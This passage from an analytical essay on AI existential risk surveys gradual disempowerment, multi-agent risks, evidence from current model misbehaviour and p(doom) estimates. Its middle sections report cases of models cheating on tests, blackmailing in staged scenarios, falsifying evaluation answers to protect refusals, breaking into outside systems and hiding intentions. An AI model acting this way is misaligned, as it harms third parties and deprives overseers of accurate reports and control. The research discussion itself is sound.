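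Good advice also helps only if people are willing to hear it. Some people may prefer an AI that confirms their opinions, and such an AI may count as aligned because it gives them what they ask for, even if they end up worse off. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers a future in which companies stop selling frank AI because it makes them look bad, and then come to believe their own reassurances. The paper finds this more plausible than expected, but still not very likely. One reason for doubt is that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and this truthfulness may extend to other subjects. Companies could also keep frank models for their own use.

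Another reason for optimism is that people could respond to a gradual problem as it developed. The critic suggests leaving much of the work until we understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help. However, people may become less able to respond as the problem grows. If a society waits until AI has replaced most of its workers, those workers can no longer win concessions by going on strike.

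Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people to react long before that. In his view, writers on gradual disempowerment describe how each change makes the next one worse but leave out how societies push back. Workers organise, voters change their minds and movements form to oppose other movements. People also act on what they expect to happen. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by making customers withdraw their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause a major social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the AI exists.

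This is a strong reason to doubt that people would gradually become powerless without resisting. But resistance might fail or come too late, and a violent struggle over AI could itself do enormous damage.

### Many systems with many owners

Critch and Krueger's 2020 report ARCHES treats aligning one AI system with one person as only the simplest case. The report is mainly about what they call prepotent AI, which would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which no group of people could stop or reverse. Prepotent AI need not come from a single developer.

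Critch and Krueger call prepotent AI misaligned if humanity could not survive it. This definition depends on what happens to people, whereas the usual ones depend on what the designers intended. They chose it because people want different things from AI, which makes it hard to say what alignment with all of them would mean, while extinction is a clear failure. They also argue that humans could not survive most of the conditions possible on Earth, such as air without oxygen. AI that changed the planet without deliberately preserving the conditions we need would therefore probably kill us.

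Their list of ways this could happen shows why they separate existential safety from alignment with a particular person. Developers might fail to realise that their AI was unstoppable, or that people could not survive it. Hackers might release it, or the developers might release it by accident. Somebody might release it deliberately, out of malice or indifference. It might also emerge from the work of many teams, none of them mainly responsible.

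AI systems that are each safe can also be dangerous together. For example, it might be safe to switch off any one system but disastrous to switch off thousands that together run a country's hospitals and power stations. Critch and Krueger warn that progress on aligning single systems could lead companies to deploy AI sooner, and so create these larger problems before anyone is ready.

Even perfectly loyal AI may give each of its owners advice that leaves them all worse off if they all follow it. Suppose two rival companies must each decide whether to keep human review of their AI's decisions. The table shows one company's gain in each case, and the other's gains follow the same pattern.

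| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps review** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company drops review** | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by dropping review, whatever its rival does, so a loyal AI advising either company would correctly recommend dropping it. If both follow this advice, they get 2 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both kept review. If the companies expect to face the same choice many times, they may do better by cooperating, because either can punish the other for breaking an agreement.

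*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies this reasoning to the leaders of governments and AI companies, and suggests that AI could help them make such agreements. But each side would need to check that the other's AI would comply. One country's AI might have to inspect all of another's code and training data, and the second country might refuse because it suspected the inspector of spying.

A failure of this kind between nuclear powers could be catastrophic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that by racing China to build superintelligence, the United States risks losing control of AI, being overtaken, or ending up in a war. A war would not require misaligned AI. Automated weapons would give leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch its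 nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system is a partial precedent.

Countries cannot measure each other's AI as easily as they can count each other's missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. One side might also fear that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines and destroy its nuclear deterrent. Some analysts think countermeasures would prevent even a superintelligence from doing this. Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack. They also describe ways AI could make war less likely, for instance by relieving scarcity and helping countries monitor arms agreements.

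A nuclear war or a takeover would be what Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, which happens suddenly. She contrasts this with an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. In her main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, AI manipulates people, makes digital and biological attacks easier, helps governments spy on their citizens, disrupts the economy and violates people's rights. A cyberattack that a healthy society would have survived might then set off an irreversible collapse. This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which institutions may stay very efficient but no longer serve people.

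Accumulative risk makes it harder to dismiss minor misalignment. Hundreds of millions of people using flattering chatbots might become worse at recognising unwelcome facts, and their society worse at dealing with emergencies. This doesn't make every small harm an existential threat. Societies have recovered from terrible wars and epidemics, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people would not repair the damage as it built up. Jedlička's complaint about missing feedback seems most justified on this point.

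### Misaligned institutions and misaligned coalitions

We could describe gradual disempowerment as misalignment at the level of institutions. People set up companies and governments to serve human purposes, but these institutions may come to pursue growth or security at people's expense. This description is useful because it makes us ask whom an AI system is aligned with. An AI that perfectly serves a company will serve the public only as well as the company does, so making AI obedient is not enough to make it safe for everyone.

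But if "misalignment" covers every institution that fails people, it covers most of what can go wrong in politics. The claim that only misalignment can cause an AI catastrophe then becomes nearly true by definition, and we learn little from it. Kulveit made a similar point in reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asking for a clearer account of what "solving alignment" means. He agrees that gradual disempowerment requires a failure of alignment if solving alignment means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But if it means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, without egregious mistakes, he thinks people could still lose their power.

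The remedies also differ. A company can retrain a model and test it again, but people have to change institutions through elections, laws, courts and protest, which are slower and usually involve opponents. It is clearer to use "misalignment" only for the goals of AI systems and to say separately that an institution has stopped serving people.

In a talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo argues against dividing risks into misuse by people and misalignment of AI. As AI systems become agents, a person will misuse one by telling it to do something harmful. From then on, it may behave just like an AI that does the same thing without being told to.

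Many defences would work against both misaligned AI and human misuse. A company needs much of the same equipment to monitor its AI for signs of a plot as it does to monitor its users. Looking for an AI's hidden goal is similar to looking for a "backdoor", a secret trigger that somebody has planted to change the AI's behaviour. A message that one AI uses to make another misbehave is much like a jailbreak written by a human.

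Ngo proposes thinking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to gain power illegitimately. Outsiders often would not need to know whether the people or the AI systems were in charge, and the size of the coalition may matter more. For example, if the main danger is terrorists making biological weapons, there is a good case for keeping powerful models out of public hands. If the main danger is governments making these weapons, the governments will have powerful AI anyway, and public models might help everyone else defend themselves.

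Ngo's proposal makes good sense for people who have to detect and stop an attack, but it is less useful for people deciding what to work on years in advance. Better training might keep an AI from developing the goal of seizing power, but it would do nothing about a president who already had that goal, and it might give the president more reliable helpers. The idea of a coalition also leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people may lose their influence even though nobody is trying to take it.

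## What misbehaviour in current AI systems shows about existential risk

Arguments about AI takeover mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet, but researchers can study how existing ones misbehave. Current models cheat on tests, ignore restrictions and, in some experiments, act against the people they work for. None of this has endangered humanity, and people disagree about how much we can infer from it about systems that could.

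Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, thinks we can learn a fair amount about existential risk from misbehaviour in current AI systems. One of his two examples is ChatGPT. In early 2023 it often stated falsehoods with confidence, and users could talk it into making racist remarks. The other is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded the agent for the game's score, which rises when a boat hits targets along the route. The agent found a place where it could circle forever, crashing into a wall and another boat, and it scored more there than it could have by racing.

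Bad results may come from a lack of ability rather than misalignment, so Dung looks for signs that each system could do what its designers wanted. Driving round the course is easier than discovering the loop, and a weaker agent that never found the loop might have raced as intended. With language models, a small change in the wording of a request can produce a much better answer, which suggests that the model was already able to give it.

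Dung concludes that misalignment is hard to predict, sometimes hard to detect, and hard to remedy. OpenAI did not foresee the circling boat, casual users may not notice when ChatGPT is wrong, and ChatGPT's falsehoods continued even though OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to stop them. Dung thinks some degree of misalignment is the normal result of machine learning.

He expects these problems to get worse as AI becomes more capable. People will struggle to check scientific work that is better than their own, and a stronger agent will find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. A system that understands its own situation might also behave well until it is strong enough to disempower humanity, and by then it may be too late to correct it.

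Dung also gives two reasons why the risk might be lower than this suggests. Companies have less reason to release misaligned systems, because they are less useful. More capable systems may also learn more accurately from human feedback, which would make some training methods work better. His two examples cannot show which effects are stronger, but there is now much more evidence.

### Predicting, detecting and remedying misalignment today

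Developers still fail to predict some serious misbehaviour. During four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real computer systems that belonged to outsiders. Each model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic later concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real, and had recklessly continued the task. Tests before release had not led the company to expect misalignment this severe.

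The incidents were also hard to detect. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A search of roughly 481 million found no others as serious. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. When Anthropic later tested its monitors on the transcript, one type missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the events as not real. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack, so the right tools could have detected it.

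A less serious case came to light after two months. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police, which the model used to send a false tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. In its October report, Anthropic also described Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and getting around restrictions on paid data. The company switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

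These incidents happened during tests rather than customer use, but they affected real websites and companies. The problem is not confined to Anthropic. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British evaluation found agents from both companies taking unauthorised actions online.

The evidence on remedies is more encouraging. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives an example in which an agent had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and then finished without filing a report. The rates in December 2026 varied enormously:

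| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheated least, so cheating does not simply rise with capability. Anthropic found a similar improvement when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still a high rate for an action this harmful.

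Telling models to behave is a weaker remedy. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions against cheating made four models cheat more.

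Dung's claims about prediction and detection therefore hold up well, but his claim about remedies needs qualifying, because developers can greatly reduce a fault once they know about it. However, low cheating rates cover only the kinds of cheating testers can recognise, and Dung worried that more capable systems would find ways to cheat that nobody had thought of.

### Whether a small fault spreads

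*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that a model's cheating on minor tasks is a warning about its behaviour when more is at stake. This might be true of a language model, unlike a calculator with one faulty key, because training one bad habit into a language model can change its behaviour in many other situations.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code and also began giving toxic and harmful answers to general questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by another team, says the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and one of the open Qwen models. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same kind of insecure code presented as educational. The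 insecure code therefore did not cause the change by itself, and it mattered whether the assistant in the examples seemed to have a good reason for writing it.

*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* suggests that a model infers from its training examples what sort of character would behave that way, and then plays that character elsewhere. Secretly giving people dangerous code would suggest a malicious assistant, but providing the same code for a lesson would not. The post also cites an experiment in which models trained to cheat at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, later produced fantasies about establishing dictatorships.

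A company is unlikely to train a product on deliberately insecure code, but models can learn to cheat during ordinary training. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks from Claude's development. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, the model also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious people and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do these things. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study that again found that cheating in training led to more serious misconduct.

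The effect of instructions also fits the idea that the model is playing a role. Strict instructions against cheating made later sabotage and lying more likely, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. A model that cheats despite strict orders is behaving more like a rogue than one that cheats when nobody objects. The forum post on role inference reports that simply telling the model the bad examples were bad could stop the misconduct from spreading.

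These experiments weaken the assumption that a small fault in training leads only to a small fault in behaviour, but they do not show that the resulting model has a stable plan. A model may praise dictators because it is playing a villain, and then stop when the conversation changes. Such a model might also be easier to catch than one with a single hidden flaw, because it would shock its users long before it could threaten anyone's survival. The model in Anthropic's study might be harder to catch, because it had learned to hide its intentions.

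### Staged conflicts and talking apes

Researchers also put models in fictional situations where the models could gain by harming their employers. In experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers often harmed them when facing replacement or conflicting goals. Anthropic tested 16 models, according to Willison in *Agentic Misalignment*. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and similar misconduct at rates as high as 96%.

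*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and some researchers thought they would soon be talking with apes. Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were prompting Nim's signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and consisted of repeated demands for an orange.

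Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute think some studies of AI "scheming" repeat these mistakes. They say the studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack proper comparisons, don't clearly define what would count as scheming, and describe the results as if models had human beliefs and desires. The popular anecdote that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind leaves out that a researcher suggested using the hiring site and did the browsing for the model.

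Summerfield and colleagues criticise the blackmail study for using a story that pushed the model towards blackmail. The story ruled out other ways to achieve the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment therefore showed that models can blackmail people, but gave little idea of how often they would do so in ordinary work. A model that receives conflicting instructions may follow either of them. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may sometimes recommend the second. Summerfield and colleagues argue that some alarming experiments have the same structure as this harmless example, but with a more frightening story.

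They also compare a model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly does not make someone likely to hurt people after the show. This is a strong reason not to infer a lasting goal from one fictional scene, but it is less reassuring about what an agent might do. An actor uses a fake gun, whereas an AI agent with access to a company's email can send real threats while playing its part. If a role leads an agent to do serious damage, the victims are harmed whether or not it had a deeper desire to do so.

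*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the complaint about missing comparisons. The researchers showed models transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether that AI had followed its instructions. The right answer was always no, but the models were also told that developers would use a "no" to train future AI not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. When the researchers instead said that the wrong answer would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

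The difference must have come from the stated consequence, since the transcripts and the right answers stayed the same. Neither a frightening story nor a general inability to read the transcripts can explain it. Having to choose between two labels doesn't fully explain it either, because some Claude models still gave wrong answers when they could also decline to answer, at a rate of 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

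This is better evidence of goal-directed misbehaviour than a single blackmail story, but the models seemed to be protecting an AI's willingness to refuse to help with mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems, rather than pursuing world domination. Many people would sympathise with that goal. Even so, nobody had authorised the models to falsify their answers, and people who rely on AI to evaluate other AI need to be able to trust its reports.

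The same study found large differences between models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with work it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and ten others never did in a combined 200 runs. Gemini misbehaved at similar rates whether it remarked that it might be in a test (7 of 12 runs) or not (4 of 8). Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these rates as estimates of behaviour in normal use, because they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

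Anthropic now blames the original blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company claims to have completely removed this behaviour from newer models. If the claim is true, the fault was easier to fix than Dung might have expected. The other failures in the 2026 study suggest that fixing one known scenario does not fix all similar ones.

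Real incidents are harder to dismiss as staged, but they also need careful interpretation. Anthropic first said that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of an exercise. It later admitted that Claude's statements about its beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what it believed. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. This supports Summerfield and colleagues' warning against taking a model's stated thoughts literally, although in this case doing so had made the model look better than it was.

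### Whether errors follow a consistent goal

An AI that makes random mistakes may cause accidents, but a successful takeover would probably require many actions that all serve the same end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how consistent AI errors are by dividing them into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always outputs 3 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that outputs 3 half the time and −3 the other half averages 0, so it has no bias and a variance of 9. Both are equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first model and 100% for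 the second.

The researchers tested several models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually asking each question at least 30 times. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

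Hägele and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Some of the incidents fit this description. The murder tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned seeing someone who matched the description, but the web page gave no description. It is hard to think of a goal this claim would serve, other than completing the form. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a fictional company founder wants to hide a suspicious payment from investors. GPT-5.5 was too obedient in some runs, where it helped him alter the records, and not obedient enough in others, where it warned the investors behind his back.

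But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 40 and a variance of 60, and a larger one has 2 and 8. Incoherence rises from 60% to 80% even though variance falls. The larger model is much better at getting what it aims for, which matters more for a takeover than how its remaining error is split between bias and variance.

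The measure also compares separate attempts rather than the steps within one attempt. An agent that ignored humanity in 99 runs and carried out a flawless plan against it in the hundredth would score as extremely inconsistent, even though one success could be enough to cause a catastrophe. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points. Although its behaviour varied between runs, the models in these incidents kept working on the exercise they had been given in runs that lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

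Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose tasks where the training objective was roughly what people wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more accurately, and consistent error could come to dominate. People who expect a takeover worry most about this situation. The paper is therefore better evidence against the idea that capable AI will automatically become a single-minded optimiser than against the danger of a badly chosen reward. Hägele and colleagues conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes relatively more important.

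### Which parts of the argument the evidence supports

Anyone arguing from these failures to an existential threat would have to show that misalignment exists, that it is severe enough for a system to accept humanity's permanent disempowerment, that it is stable across situations, that it involves power-seeking, and that an attempt to take power could succeed.

| Finding | Exists | Severe | Stable | Power-seeking | Could succeed |
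|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | Yes, after unusual training | Weak support: hostile words | Spreads to other topics | No | No |
| Cheating in training that spreads | Yes | Weak support: sabotage in tests | Spreads to other tasks | Weak support | No |
| Staged conflicts, 2025 | Yes, in fiction | Weak support | Doubtful | Yes, in fiction | No |
| Staged conflicts, 2026 | Yes, in fiction | No | Varies by model and scenario | Some: influence over training | No |
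| Break-ins during cybersecurity exercises | Yes | No | Partly: recurred in simulations | Yes, for the task only | Only against a few companies' systems |
| False tip and other website incidents | Yes | No | Unclear | Little or none | No |
| Gray Swan's cheating rates | Yes | No | Varies greatly by model | No | No |

There is now very strong evidence that misalignment exists. Thorstad objected that many examples of misgeneralised goals, such as the agent that hoarded keys, came from very simple systems. That objection no longer applies to misalignment in general, because some of the most capable models have since misbehaved in complex environments. He also objected that no known failure comes close to the severity an existential catastrophe would require, and that is still true.

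The break-ins are the most informative about power-seeking. Mythos 5 needed an online account to continue its task, so it looked for money and for other people's credentials to get one. Nobody had given it the goal of acquiring either, which makes this a small, real example of instrumental convergence. It supports the claim that agents will seek resources when a task calls for them, but the models did not seek resources beyond that. Anthropic found no goals outside the assigned task, no coordination between copies, and no attempt to evade oversight.

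Anthropic treats ordinary misalignment and catastrophic risk as separate questions. In a pilot report on its models from summer 2025, Anthropic (2025) assesses the risk that the models' own actions could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It counts flattery and cheating on programming tests as misalignment but leaves them out of this assessment, and it concludes that the models posed no significant catastrophic risk.

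### How far good behaviour today can reassure us

Current models usually do what people ask. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, says the company's monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of responses. Across a billion responses, that could still be nearly 2,000 cases.

We can learn less from the behaviour of current AI systems about a system that could overpower humans than about one that couldn't, because a misaligned system might behave well until it had the chance to succeed. How much good behaviour should reassure us depends on how likely such a system would be to reveal its misalignment before then.

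Let p be the probability, before any testing, that a system would seize power if it could. Let q be the chance that such a system would pass every test anyway. If a harmless system always passes, the probability that a system which has passed is dangerous is

p × q / (p × q + 1 − p)

Suppose p, the probability before testing that a system is dangerous, is 10%. If a dangerous system would pass the tests only 5% of the time, a clean record lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If it would pass half the time, the probability falls to about 5%. If it would pass 95% of the time, a clean record barely lowers the probability, to about 9.5%.

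There is some reason to think q is fairly low for today's models. They often misbehave in plain view, and Claude did not try to hide what it had done in any of the four break-ins. But there are signs that models' behaviour depends on who seems to be watching. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily if researchers said that no outsider would see the answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models in a British test would not admit to cheating when asked.

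Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. A model that misbehaved in 14% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing nothing in 20 runs, the number Lynch and colleagues used for each model in a scenario. Larger tests can solve that problem, but they can't show what a system would do if it behaves differently when it has a real chance of winning.

Developers often base their confidence in a new model on its similarity to earlier ones. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". According to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*, much of the company's confidence came from the model's similarity to earlier ones that people had used widely without serious trouble. This reasoning is sensible when each model is only slightly more capable than the last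 and has much the same opportunities. It is weaker if a new model is the first that could expect to gain more from a takeover than from cooperating, because no earlier model would have had the same reason to misbehave.

Bad behaviour in current systems is also limited evidence about existential risk. A model that cheats on a programming test may be careless about rules but have no interest in power over people, and a more capable successor might be equally uninterested. A more informative test would let an agent break rules to get something it seems to want, with no sign that anyone is watching. Researchers can start with small prizes and increase them as they learn more. They cannot safely offer a system a real chance to take over the world, so their conclusions will always go partly beyond what anyone has observed.

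## What probability estimates of AI catastrophe measure

Nobody can safely test whether an AI system would take over the world if it could, so estimates of how likely a catastrophe is rely on judgement. Many people give a single figure, called their "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people discovered these figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The figures were often 10% or 20% and sometimes much higher, but the people giving them were not all estimating the same thing.

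### One set of beliefs, several figures

Suppose Maria thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will take over this century, and a 50% chance that a takeover would end in human extinction. She sees a further 10% chance that people will permanently lose power in some other way, for instance to a dictator with obedient AI. She puts the chance of a takeover before 2040 at 5%. She thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will slow AI down, and that the chance of a takeover this century is 8% if they do and 32% if they don't.

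| Question | Maria's answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI take over by 2040? | 5% |
| Will AI cause human extinction this century? | 10% |
| Will AI take over this century? | 20% |
| Will AI lead to permanent disempowerment by any route this century? | 30% |
| Will AI take over this century if governments don't slow it down? | 32% |

Maria could honestly give any of these figures as her p(doom). She might also think there is a 60% chance that misaligned AI will kill at least a thousand people in an accident, which would be terrible but not existential. If she became certain that AI would be aligned and would never seize power, her estimates for takeover and extinction would fall to zero, but her estimate for permanent disempowerment would still be 10%.

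In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano gave different probabilities for different bad outcomes: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly damaged its future by then. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes only the 46% in its list of expert estimates, alongside 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun. It warns that people define "doom" differently, but a reader who skipped the warning would conclude that Christiano was far more worried than Hinton.

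Hinton has also given more than one figure. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, quote him as saying that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and elsewhere that the risk "of the existential threat" is more than 50%. Other well-known figures are for vaguer events that don't clearly require extinction, or even a permanent loss. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei gave a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

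The estimates also cover very different periods. Carlsmith originally estimated a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues defend a minimum of 5% over several thousand years.

Some very high estimates are also conditional. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Someone could put the chance of extinction in that case at 90%, but think there is only a 30% chance that anyone will build superintelligence this way, and so put the risk from this route at 27%.

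### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the most widely quoted survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people, about 15%, replied. The answers are now mainly of historical interest. As a group, the respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047.

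*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates from 1,321 people, about half of its respondents, of how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. For example, the answers 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% have the same median and mean.

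The remaining respondents received one of two narrower versions of the question. One added a 100-year time limit, and the median answer was also 5%. The other asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%.

Researchers gave a higher probability to a catastrophe caused by people losing control of AI than to a catastrophe caused by AI in general. These estimates are inconsistent, because the first event is one kind of the second and can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions of the question at random, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording apparently made a large difference. Perhaps the mention of losing control gave people a definite story to imagine, which often seems more likely than a general event that includes it. The higher number for the version closest to misalignment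 therefore doesn't show that researchers consider misalignment more dangerous than all the risks from AI combined.

Answers to the survey's other questions also depended on wording. When researchers chose the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better than people, their forecast was 17 years away. When they instead gave probabilities for fixed years, it was 34 years away. Asking about automating every occupation rather than every task moved the forecast from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

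Critics often complain that people worried about AI were more likely to take part in the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. But if people who have thought little about the subject give the same answer as everyone else, that answer may not reflect much expertise. Grace and colleagues themselves say that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skills and should not be treated as a reliable guide.

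Changing the audience can affect the answers even more than changing the wording. Before a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the organisers put a slightly modified version of the question to people who had chosen to attend. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers 241 AI models gave to the survey's question. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so they are not equivalent to 241 independent experts. Their 10% estimate is probably better evidence of what people have written about the risk than of the risk itself.

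Other surveys that seem to contradict this one measured something else. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential risk was not the main concern of the more than 4,000 researchers who answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation, which is already happening, as their main worry. AI Impacts notes that the survey's response rate was only 4%.

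*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy view doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe. Someone may support a slowdown because they think even a 1% risk of extinction is far too high to accept, or oppose one despite putting the risk at 20% because they think it would only help a more reckless country.

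*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much a forecast can depend on policy. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They thought 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five. But "catastrophic" here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million people is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. The study's figures are therefore estimates of serious harm and shouldn't be quoted as estimates of existential risk.

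### Christiano and Hubinger

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that ordinary people, or even Donald Trump, would have no more chance of stopping them than one person has of stopping the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that humanity would no longer govern itself even if they didn't.

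He found it hard to say what "high" meant. If companies developed AI as fast as possible, he thought the chance of a takeover in those three years was "something like a coin flip". He hoped governments would intervene and lower it.

In an interview published a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano discussed only the next year. He called the risk of takeover "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slowed. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

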